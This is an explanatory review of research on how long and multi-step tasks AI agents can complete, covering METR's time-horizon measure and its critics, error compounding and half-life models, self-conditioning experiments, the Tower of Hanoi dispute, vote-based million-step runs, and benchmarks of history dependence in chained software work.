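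The resulting curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them three. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would require a much larger improvement, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

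To check that the bend wasn't just a result of a more flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their statistical models to some groups of related tasks and predicted the results on others. Their predictions beat the straight-line version's on all 12 scores they used. Most of the gain came from AI models of about the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The re-analysis therefore changes the early horizon estimates more than the recent ones, and it does not change METR's finding of exponential growth.

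The flat stretch suggests that a task can take a person ten times as long without being much harder for an AI. One possible reason is that people spend the extra minutes reading, typing and looking things up, which are easy for a model. This would fit the view that length alone doesn't make agents fail, at least on short tasks. But nobody has broken down those minutes to check, and the flat stretch might be an accident of the tasks METR had in that range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with human time again. That could be because longer tasks demand more insight or because length itself starts to cause failures, and the spline would look the same either way.

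Nguyen and Fithian's method gives each model an ability score. After they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons (the R² was 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Oddly, the scores were visibly closer to the published horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved estimates of the horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be an excellent record of general ability on these tasks, even though it is labelled in hours.

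The re-analysis assumes that one number describes each task's difficulty and one number describes each model's ability, so it can't show that a single ability explains performance on both short and long tasks. Its data also covers only tasks of up to 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the roughly straight relationship between human time and difficulty should continue beyond that point, where the curve might flatten again or become much steeper. TH2, which came out a month later, has much longer tasks, and its horizons depend on how human time and difficulty are related beyond 30 hours.

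### Whose time the clock measures

Other critics question the human times. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects, among other things, that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of the researchers' own peers. The people METR timed were unusual, since most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR responds that they were skilled professionals with relevant experience, as its definition of human time requires.

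Kwa and colleagues found evidence themselves that a task's measured length depends on who is timed. They timed both maintainers and outside contractors on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, and the contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. Agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, a 16-hour horizon based on contractors' times would correspond to roughly one to three hours of a maintainer's work. METR acknowledges that its times probably overestimate how long such work takes an expert in their normal job. That fits its definition, which counts a newcomer's time, but it means an employer can't convert a time horizon directly into days of an experienced employee's work.

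Another bias works in the opposite direction and makes tasks look shorter. METR averages only the successful attempts, so if someone gives up after six hours, that time doesn't count toward the task's estimated length. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, so nearly half were left out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that METR acknowledges this bias.

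In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such errors could matter. Accounting for the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's times are all off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same.

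A bias that affects long tasks more than short ones could still change the rate. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to its stronger people, which ErnestScribbler was unable to test. Those tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older ones. One result suggests that the way human time is measured can also affect the rate. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known open-source programs, using estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who knew the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for models of the same period on METR's own tasks. They suspect that these estimates understate a contractor's time more on easy repairs than on difficult ones, which would exaggerate the difference in length between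 them and make progress look faster.

Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic, largely quoting METR's own list of limitations. A computer scores every task, none involves dealing with other people or agents, few require the worker to use a limited resource sparingly, and few have severe consequences for a single mistake. METR replies that agents do worse on the messier tasks in its suite but have improved on them at about the same rate as on the tidier ones. This is a reasonable defense of the trend within the suite but a weak defense of any claim about work in general, because a computer scored even the messiest tasks.

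### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to METR's chart after it added Claude Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus argued that a 50% success rate is an arbitrary and low bar because unreliability has been the key problem with generative AI. Some commentators had worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that the existing tasks would still leave plenty of room for improvement if METR required success 80% or 95% of the time, and that METR had published no results for 95% or 99%.

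He is right that the suite could still measure higher reliability after it had become too easy to measure the 50% horizon. The agent in the worked example has an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours, well within the range where METR has timed people. Its curve reaches 95% at about half an hour and 99% at less than five minutes, but these two figures come from the formula, not from measurements. They show why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and accurate human times for all of them. Also, if the scoring programs for two tasks in a hundred rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

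METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate. In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. But a similar trend wouldn't make the agents reliable. If the 80% horizon stays at a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, newer agents would take more than eight months to reach 80% success on tasks of a length that an earlier agent completed 50% of the time. Reaching 99% would take about 28 months, assuming the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape at higher success rates.

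Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement comes from the software around the models (the scaffold), such as tools that run and check code, more than from the models themselves. The time horizon can't separate the two, because METR measures the model and scaffold together. METR's move between two systems for running its tests provides a little evidence. On the same tasks, o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the old system and 78 minutes with the new one, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes with the old system and 6.0 minutes with the new one. Both models scored significantly better with the old system, but the other three models in the comparison showed no significant difference. These effects are small compared with the gap between GPT-4o and o3, but two systems built for the same purpose may differ much less than a bare model and one with every modern tool.

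## How small errors add up over many easy steps

An agent can fail a long task even when no step is hard, because each step adds another chance of error. This is called *error compounding*. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and the task requires every step to be right, with no chance to repair mistakes. The agent's chance of completing n steps is then p^n. With 99% accuracy per step, it has a 90% chance of completing ten steps, a 37% chance of completing a hundred, and less than a 1% chance of completing five hundred.

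To find how many steps the agent can complete at a chosen success rate s, we solve p^n = s for n, which gives n = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When accuracy is high, the task length an agent can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can do tasks ten times as long. On a test made up of single steps, going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of less than one point, so progress seems to be stalling. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns. A model at 99% can double the length of its tasks by reaching 99.5%, and double it again by reaching about 99.75%.

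If the accumulation of small errors were the full explanation, models that can prove theorems would fail at billing migrations simply because a migration gives them more chances to make a mistake, as Bricken suspected in 2025.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025), a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied the same idea to METR's data. METR's tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps, so he counted minutes of human time instead. He assumed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that the work would take a person. The agent's success rate then has a half-life, as a radioactive sample does. It halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, and that amount is METR's 50% time horizon.

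The model explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by doing one day's work twice. Ord points out that an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also accounts for METR's finding that the 50% and 80% horizons double at nearly the same rate, since halving the failure rate doubles both.

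Ord's model assumes a constant failure rate, which implies that an agent's 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of its 50% horizon. The 50% horizon should therefore be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9. Ord thought this was close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. But Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six across models, so the error in Ord's model is systematic. Real success rates start to drop sooner than a constant failure rate implies, and then drop more slowly. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, Ord's model gives a 6% chance of success on a 64-hour task, while a typical METR curve gives 23%.

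Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve has an extra parameter, k, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if k is one and falls if k is less than one. Hamilton's estimates of k were below one for every model and clustered around 0.6. METR's ratios roughly agree, since they correspond to k between about 0.63 and 0.82. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute falls as it gets further into a task. He also warned that we can't learn much from the data about very reliable work. The Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long.

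However, Ord had raised another possible cause of a flattened curve in a 2025 footnote. Suppose that, at every task length, the agent has a half-life of four hours on half of the tasks and 15 minutes on the other half. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the agent's overall 50% horizon is about 45 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 10 minutes, a ratio of 4.5. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the group with the four-hour half-life, so the average failure rate seems to fall with length.

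Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, METR's curve is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay level or rise within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish these cases. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because both require two hours without a failure. Succeeding at the two-hour task is more likely than succeeding twice at the one-hour task if the rate falls as the agent proceeds, and less likely if it rises.

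Zhao made this comparison with METR's public data and found no model whose failure rate clearly falls. For the five strongest models in the original suite, the evidence pointed to a rising rate. The evidence from the newer suite is less clear, because the result disappears for tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that long and short tasks have the same mix of forgiving and unforgiving ones. Because METR never gives agents the first half of a task by itself, a rising rate could mean either that agents get worse as they go or that long tasks are harder per minute from the start.

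Recovery from mistakes explains less of the gap than one might expect. If an agent repairs a fixed share of its mistakes, its failure rate is lower but constant, so its 50% horizon is still 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon. Recovery would flatten the curve only if it worked better on longer tasks, perhaps because they give more time to notice mistakes. Ord suggested that this might be why people's success rates decline more slowly than agents'. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time at an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours if the failure rate is constant, but they were still above 20%. However, their curve combines people of different abilities, which would flatten it just as mixing tasks does.

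Small models, at least, don't often recover from their errors. In *ReflectPO*, a 2026 paper on training agents to correct themselves, a stronger model looked for errors in runs by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. The paper reports that the agent later repaired about 19% of its erroneous steps. At that rate, recovery would make the tasks it can complete only about a quarter longer.

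So the mixture of tasks is the most plausible explanation of the gap. If Zhao's results for the strongest models hold up, the mixture may also make it harder to see some compounding that is worse than Ord first supposed.

### Keeping a running total

METR's longer tasks are usually also harder, so they aren't ideal for studying the effect of length alone. Sinha and colleagues built a task whose steps stay equally easy however many there are. The model gets a dictionary of a hundred common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't need to plan, because it is given each word to look up, and it needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary.

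In one experiment, Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Google's Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had an 86% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

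Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an answer as correct if it followed from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. This accuracy fell as the turns went by, whereas it would have stayed level if compounding errors were the only problem.

During a run, the text in the context window gets longer and more of it is wrong. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record of the model's earlier answers with one containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free record, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so the length of the text alone lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost unaffected by length. But all of these models became less accurate as the share of errors in the record increased. Sinha and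 colleagues call this *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from the models' early training in predicting text, since the most likely continuation of a long list of wrong sums may well be another wrong sum.

Self-conditioning disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as reinforcement learning had trained them to do. Their accuracy at turn 100 was then about the same however many earlier answers in the record were wrong, even when all of them were. The training may have taught the models to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the record. It may also have helped that the software deleted each turn's reasoning before the next turn. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

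Other remedies were less successful. When told to recheck the previous total in every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 models often made mistakes in the checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly. Deleting all but the last few turns worked well, but only because a running total depends on nothing except the previous total, which is true of few software projects.

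Thinking also lets a model do many steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each of the leading models of 2025 could add up in one turn, correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking, none of the models they tried managed more than six words. The table gives the results with thinking. Its last column shows the accuracy per word that would produce each result if errors simply compounded.

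| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the implied difference in accuracy per step is less than 0.2 percentage points. An ordinary benchmark of short questions would hardly detect a difference that small. The implied accuracies are rough because a model that thinks can go back and correct a sum.

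How much self-conditioning matters outside this task is less clear. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic agent benchmarks, and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning. In one case, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent that doesn't know how to find a product would do the same thing, so these failures may have had nothing to do with earlier mistakes.

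### Other tests with easy steps

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, used even simpler tasks, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. No letter depends on any other, so if a model handled each one independently, its accuracy would follow p^n. But in all 19 combinations of model and task, including some with GPT-5 and Grok 4, accuracy stayed high up to a certain length and then collapsed much faster than compounding would predict. The collapse came at lengths between 7 and 344, far too short to fill a context window, although each prompt contained ten problems, so the models wrote about ten times that much.

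When researchers lengthen a single task in these controlled tests, models do worse than p^n, the success rate implied by a constant error rate, but on METR's longer tasks they do better. We'd expect this difference if failure rates stay level or rise within a task and METR's mixture of tasks obscures this.

A model's error rate may vary even among easy steps. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger for 400 steps in non-thinking mode. At each step the model numbered the new record, added two integers, and said whether it had seen the record's code before. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps across multiple runs. Its error rate in recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second, partly because some of the later repeats were of codes from much further back.

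Serval also planted a mistake, adding ten to the record number partway through a run. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the correct number came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. For a model like this, a mistake in information it carries forward is permanent unless something outside the model supplies the correct information, which software can sometimes do easily.

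A larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, has managed a much more demanding chain. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), it had to compute an MD5 fingerprint through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers from each round to the next in the right order, and a single wrong digit would ruin the result. Of the 34 runs that produced a fingerprint with the more successful hosting provider, 21 (62%) were correct. An agent with 99% accuracy per call would have succeeded 14% of the time.

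That 62% success rate leaves out 71 runs that never produced an answer. Pai and Xian had aborted some of these during development, but many got stuck in loops or stopped early, nearly half of them within the first 24 calls. Several of the longer failed runs skipped the same eight rounds out of 64. Errors in copying numbers would be scattered at random, so these failures look more like the agent losing its place.

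Success on the MD5 task also collapsed when the software deleted the model's reasoning between turns, whereas deleting old turns had helped with the running total. This may be because the MD5 task requires the model to track its place in a procedure as well as the current numbers. These results mean there is no general rule about how much of the past an agent should see.

None of these controlled tests used the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from *ExeWorldBench* (2026), in which models write code for 3D scenes where a chain of events must happen correctly. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 working in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their original level as the number of stages rose to 13. GPT-6 Astra did noticeably better with OpenAI's own programming scaffold. These models still do worse on longer chains, but the stages are harder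 than adding two numbers, and a longer chain also makes the scene more complicated. The results therefore don't show whether the newest models still make more mistakes as easy steps accumulate.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long sequences of easy steps concerns the Tower of Hanoi, an old puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The method is simple and never changes, but n disks take at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

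In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 to write out all the moves. The models did well with small stacks, but their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero at around eight disks. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. As the puzzles neared the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

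Critics replied that the puzzle mostly tests whether a model can write out a long series of moves. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which several models wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk puzzle, which takes 32,767 moves, and nearly always got it right. Evidently, the models could produce the method and failed only at writing out the moves. Sinha and colleagues likewise attribute the collapse to execution, since the models follow the right plan for many moves before going wrong.

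Apple's own result is better evidence for the critics than the program, which many textbooks print and a model could reproduce from memory. Giving the models the method didn't help, though it should have if they had failed because they couldn't work it out.

Error compounding doesn't fully explain the collapse either. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake at around move 100, but with 12 disks it went wrong before move 50. If each move had the same chance of error, the first mistake would tend to come at about the same move in both puzzles. Perhaps a taller stack makes each move harder, or the model takes shortcuts when it faces thousands of moves.

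Shojaee and colleagues also used a puzzle called River Crossing, in which people have to cross a river in a small boat without certain combinations of them being left together. The model that made a hundred correct Hanoi moves usually broke the rules of River Crossing by about the fourth move, even in a version that needs only 11. The researchers suspect that larger versions of River Crossing are rare in training data. The contrast between the two puzzles is some of the clearest evidence that the number of steps and the difficulty of each step are different things, although the researchers treat both puzzles as tests of complexity.

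The dispute hardly matters for an agent with a terminal, because it can write and run a program to make all 32,767 moves, which takes the agent only one or two steps. It can also use programs to compute running totals and MD5 hashes. In practice, compounding errors matter when each step needs some judgment and so can't be left to an ordinary program.

### A million steps without an error

Five months after Apple's paper, a group at Cognizant got a language model to write out all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks without a mistake. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model. They called the model separately for each move and gave it only the method, the current position and the previous move. Because no call included a long history, the model's error rate stayed about the same however many disks there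 were.

That rate was still far too high for a million moves. At one error in a thousand, the chance of a flawless run would be practically zero. So for each move they asked the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. They also threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from calls where the model's reasoning had become confused.

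If the model is right with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of choosing the wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of a flawless run of a million moves is about 99.9%. At this accuracy, each vote added to the required lead lets the system handle a task about a thousand times as long with the same reliability.

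Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried a similar approach on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. It needs far fewer moves, 195 for 13 checkers of each color. They again gave the model the solution method and asked for one move at a time. The models got most moves right almost every time, but on a few moves they were wrong more than half the time, as was GPT-5.2 on the larger puzzles. On those moves, adding votes made the wrong answer more certain to win.

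These hard moves mostly differed between models, so they don't seem to be hard in themselves. When Pushkin and Abbé had a model predict the next eight moves instead of one, a bad choice sometimes led to a contradiction that the model could notice. Combining such predictions from neighboring positions let o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solve the puzzle with 13 checkers of each color. When it chose one move at a time by vote, it had succeeded in only 16% of runs with 12 of each color and in none with 13. Splitting the puzzle into single moves had protected the model from its earlier mistakes, but it had also removed the context the model needed to notice new ones.

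### Whether duration is just reliability

If a model's accuracy on single steps determined how long a task it could complete, duration would only be reliability under another name.

This is true in the million-step experiment. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the error rate from a sample of single moves, calculated how many votes they would need, and got the result they had predicted. But they had removed nearly everything that normally makes the millionth step different from the first, including the history of earlier steps.

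When a model's earlier steps stay in its context, its accuracy on a single step is a poor guide to how long it will stay correct. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, larger models kept a correct total for many more turns than smaller ones that had seemed equally good on the first turn. Limited measurement may explain some of this difference, because a hundred trials are barely enough to distinguish 99% accuracy from 99.9%. But it can't explain why accuracy fell during a run, or why planted errors made it fall further. If first-turn accuracy is taken as 99%, the horizon residual that Peng and colleagues propose would be at least ln(0.86/0.5), or 0.54, at turn 15, whereas error compounding alone would give zero.

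Duration can still be treated as just reliability if reliability is measured under the conditions of a long run, but the idea then loses most of its usefulness. We could no longer predict performance on a long task from performance on short ones, because the only way to measure a model's accuracy at step 400 would be to let it work for 400 steps.

A better argument for a single ability is that thinking helps with both long tasks and hard problems. It removed self-conditioning and multiplied the number of steps a model could do in one turn, and it is also a large part of what made models good at mathematics. So even where length itself lowers performance, the remedy wasn't specific to length.

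Some failures on long tasks come from consistent errors rather than poor reliability. When a model gets the same checkers move wrong nearly every time, the error isn't a random slip, and a longer puzzle is more likely to contain such a move. Similarly, Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, agents' repeated runs at the same task mostly have the same outcome, which is hard to explain by random slips. Agents may fail some of METR's long tasks because those tasks include a step they can't do. Those failures would be due to difficulty, even if they appear as a limit on task length.

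All these experiments leave out much of what an engineer does in a long project. Someone else had already chosen the method, divided the work into steps and decided what information each step needed. An engineer who takes over an old payments system has to do all of that, and may not learn for weeks that an early decision was wrong.

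## When earlier work makes later work harder

On a real project, an agent's early decisions stay in the code, and its later work has to fit them. A change that would be easy in a clean copy of the project may be impossible in one the agent has already damaged. *History dependence* means that earlier work makes later work harder through the text, files or mistakes it leaves behind. One form is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own errors. A bad database design can also cause trouble hundreds of steps later, even if nothing about it remains in the context window.

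### Separating history from other causes

Peng and colleagues point out that history dependence is easy to confuse with error compounding and with harder stages. They suggest a control for each. For example, in the migration that changes a schema, then the storage code, the interface and the client app, an agent might usually manage the schema but rarely finish all four changes.

Error compounding may be enough to explain this. To check, researchers could give the agent each of the four changes separately, starting from correct code, and multiply the success rates. If the product matches the success rate on the whole migration, compounding is enough to explain the result. Alternatively, the client app may be the hardest part. To rule that out, researchers would compare short and long tasks whose stages have equal success rates.

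A test for history dependence would keep the stage the same and change what the agent inherits. In some runs, the agent would start work on the client app from its own earlier changes, and in others it would start from an engineer's correct version. The files and the text in the context window need separate controls, because restarting the agent with an empty context window leaves any faults in the files, and swapping in correct files leaves the earlier text in context.

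### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues combine these ideas in their horizon residual. Researchers first divide the task into stages and prepare a checkpoint for each one, which is a saved copy of the project with all the earlier stages correctly done. They run the agent from each checkpoint many times to estimate its success rates, q₁, q₂ and so on. The product of these rates is the success rate they expect on the whole task. Then they run the same agent on the whole task from the beginning, and take the natural logarithm of the ratio:

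residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

Suppose a task consists of four repairs, and the agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time when it starts from a checkpoint. The expected success rate for the whole task is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the agent completes all four repairs only 10% of the time, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41, and its success rate is about a quarter of the expected rate. A residual of zero would mean error compounding accounts for the whole decline. A negative residual would mean the agent does better on the whole task than expected, perhaps because it becomes familiar with the project or corrects earlier mistakes.

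The residual also splits into one term per stage. Let r₁ be the success rate on the first repair in the whole run, r₂ the success rate on the second among runs that got the first right, and so on. The observed success rate is the product of these, so

residual = ln(q₁/r₁) + ln(q₂/r₂) + ln(q₃/r₃) + ln(q₄/r₄)

Peng and colleagues imagine terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which correspond to these success rates:

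| Repair | From a checkpoint | In the whole run | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

An investigation would naturally start with the third repair, which has the largest drop, but the problem may have begun earlier. For instance, the first repair may have left a fault that no test caught until the third. Earlier work can't explain the term for the first repair, because nothing came before it. If that term isn't due to chance, it must come from something else about the whole run, such as longer instructions or a budget that the agent has to spread over four repairs.

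A positive residual therefore shows a mismatch but not its cause. An agent that gets an hour for each of four separate repairs has four hours in total, which may be more than it gets for the whole task. A checkpoint may also show the agent where one stage ends and how somebody else solved it. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing, for example by clearing the context window halfway through, and see whether the residual shrinks. Peng and colleagues accept that two reasonable ways of preparing checkpoints could give residuals with opposite signs, in which case they would draw no conclusion.

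The measure is also noisy. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, the paper's approximation puts the residual in the example between about 0.5 and 2.3, so the agent could be doing anywhere from slightly less than twice as badly as expected to ten times as badly. Most of the uncertainty comes from the whole task, which would have only five successes.

### Fixing bugs on top of earlier fixes

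*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) is the software study closest to this design. It arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects in 100 chains, nearly all of them three bugs long. The fixes in each chain touch some of the same code. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, attempted the chains under three conditions. In the first, the agent started each bug with the human developers' fixes for all the earlier bugs in place. In the second, it worked on top of its own earlier changes but began each bug with an empty context window. In the third, it worked on top of its own changes and kept the transcript of its earlier work.

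On average, the agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. Every model did worse when it started from its own code, under each of three methods of managing the context window.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
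| Agent's own changes and transcript | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

The files made the later bugs harder to fix. The bugs weren't harder in themselves, because GPT-5.5 fixed more of them when the earlier fixes were correct. The transcript didn't cause the problem either, since GPT-5.5 did somewhat better with it and the average for all seven models barely changed, from 36.5% to 36.9%.

The effect is much smaller for whole chains. Agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code, and in 17.0% when they built on their own changes. The attempts from correct code were separate runs, so 20.0% is a rough estimate of the expected success rate needed to calculate the residual. The residual is then ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the four-repair example.

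Success per bug fell by more than a third, but success per chain hardly fell. A chain fails as soon as the agent misses one bug, and missing another doesn't change that result. Most of the extra failures must therefore have come in chains where the agent had already missed a bug, so history dependence mostly turned one failure into two or three. As long as its earlier fixes passed their tests, the agent did nearly as well on its own code as on the developers' code.

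How the later fixes failed supports this reading. In a chain from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the developers' fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. When it later made the correct change for another bug, the test still failed because the supporting changes in the other three files were missing. Unnecessary edits can also cause failures. In another project, an agent rewrote three files it didn't need to touch, and its fix for a later bug in two of them failed all eight tests. But where Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, omissions outnumbered unnecessary edits by about nine to one. An engineer who inherited the same incomplete code and knew only about the latest bug might well have failed too.

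Jin and colleagues calculate that 48% of the failures on second and third bugs (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same model fixed when it started from correct code. This probably overstates the effect of earlier work, because agents are inconsistent. If an agent with a 70% chance of fixing a bug fails once, it still has a 70% chance of fixing it on a fresh attempt from the same code.

The way they selected chains may also widen the gap. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had fixed more than half of the bugs when starting from correct code. They wanted to exclude bugs too hard to be informative, but the rule also favors bugs that become easier once the developers' earlier fixes are in place.

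### Building on larger pieces of work

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the release histories of seven open-source projects to build sequences of 9 to 23 stages. They estimate that most stages would take a developer one to three days. An agent receives a written specification for each stage after finishing any prerequisite stages, and it works on the same code throughout. For comparison, agents also attempted each stage separately, starting from a correct copy of the project.

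The agents scored about 80% or more on separate stages, but the best score on the continuous projects was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% on separate stages to 21.1% on the continuous project.

Each of these scores combines the share of required new tests that pass with the share of changed test results that are improvements. An agent that passes 90% of the new tests but breaks one old test for every new one it passes would score about 64%. The scores therefore aren't success rates, and we can't multiply them to get an expected success rate for a whole project. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, passed every test for only 13.37% of stages in the continuous projects.

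Agents added features at a nearly steady rate throughout the projects, but the number of old features they had broken kept growing. Part of the fall in the score may come from counting the same failure repeatedly, since a test that breaks at the third stage and stays broken can lower the score at many later stages. The lasting failure harms whoever uses the software, but the lower scores it causes aren't evidence that the agent found the later stages harder.

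The 80% figure is partly a result of the study's design. The annotators wanted to remove failures caused by unclear instructions, so they revised the specifications until strong models typically reached 80% to 90% on separate stages. The comparison with the continuous projects is still informative because the agents worked from the same specifications there, but it doesn't show that agents can do 80% of such work when nobody has clarified the specifications for them.

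Earlier work sometimes made later stages easier. In the first half of a project, after some initial exploration, agents typically needed fewer turns on a stage than when they attempted it separately (about 0.83 times as many at the lowest point), because they already knew the code. Their effort rose again later as they spent more time on accumulated errors.

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tested newer models on still larger pieces of work. Their 69 tasks have 5 to 15 stages each, and agents have two to four hours per stage. In one task, the agent first writes an interpreter in Java for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it one version at a time to 5.5. An agent solves a task only if it passes every stage.

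Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the nine models, passed 56.8% of the individual stages but solved only 18.5% of the tasks. Thirty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model. Across all nine, agents passed a stage 70.2% of the time if they had passed the one before, but only 14.1% of the time if they had failed it.

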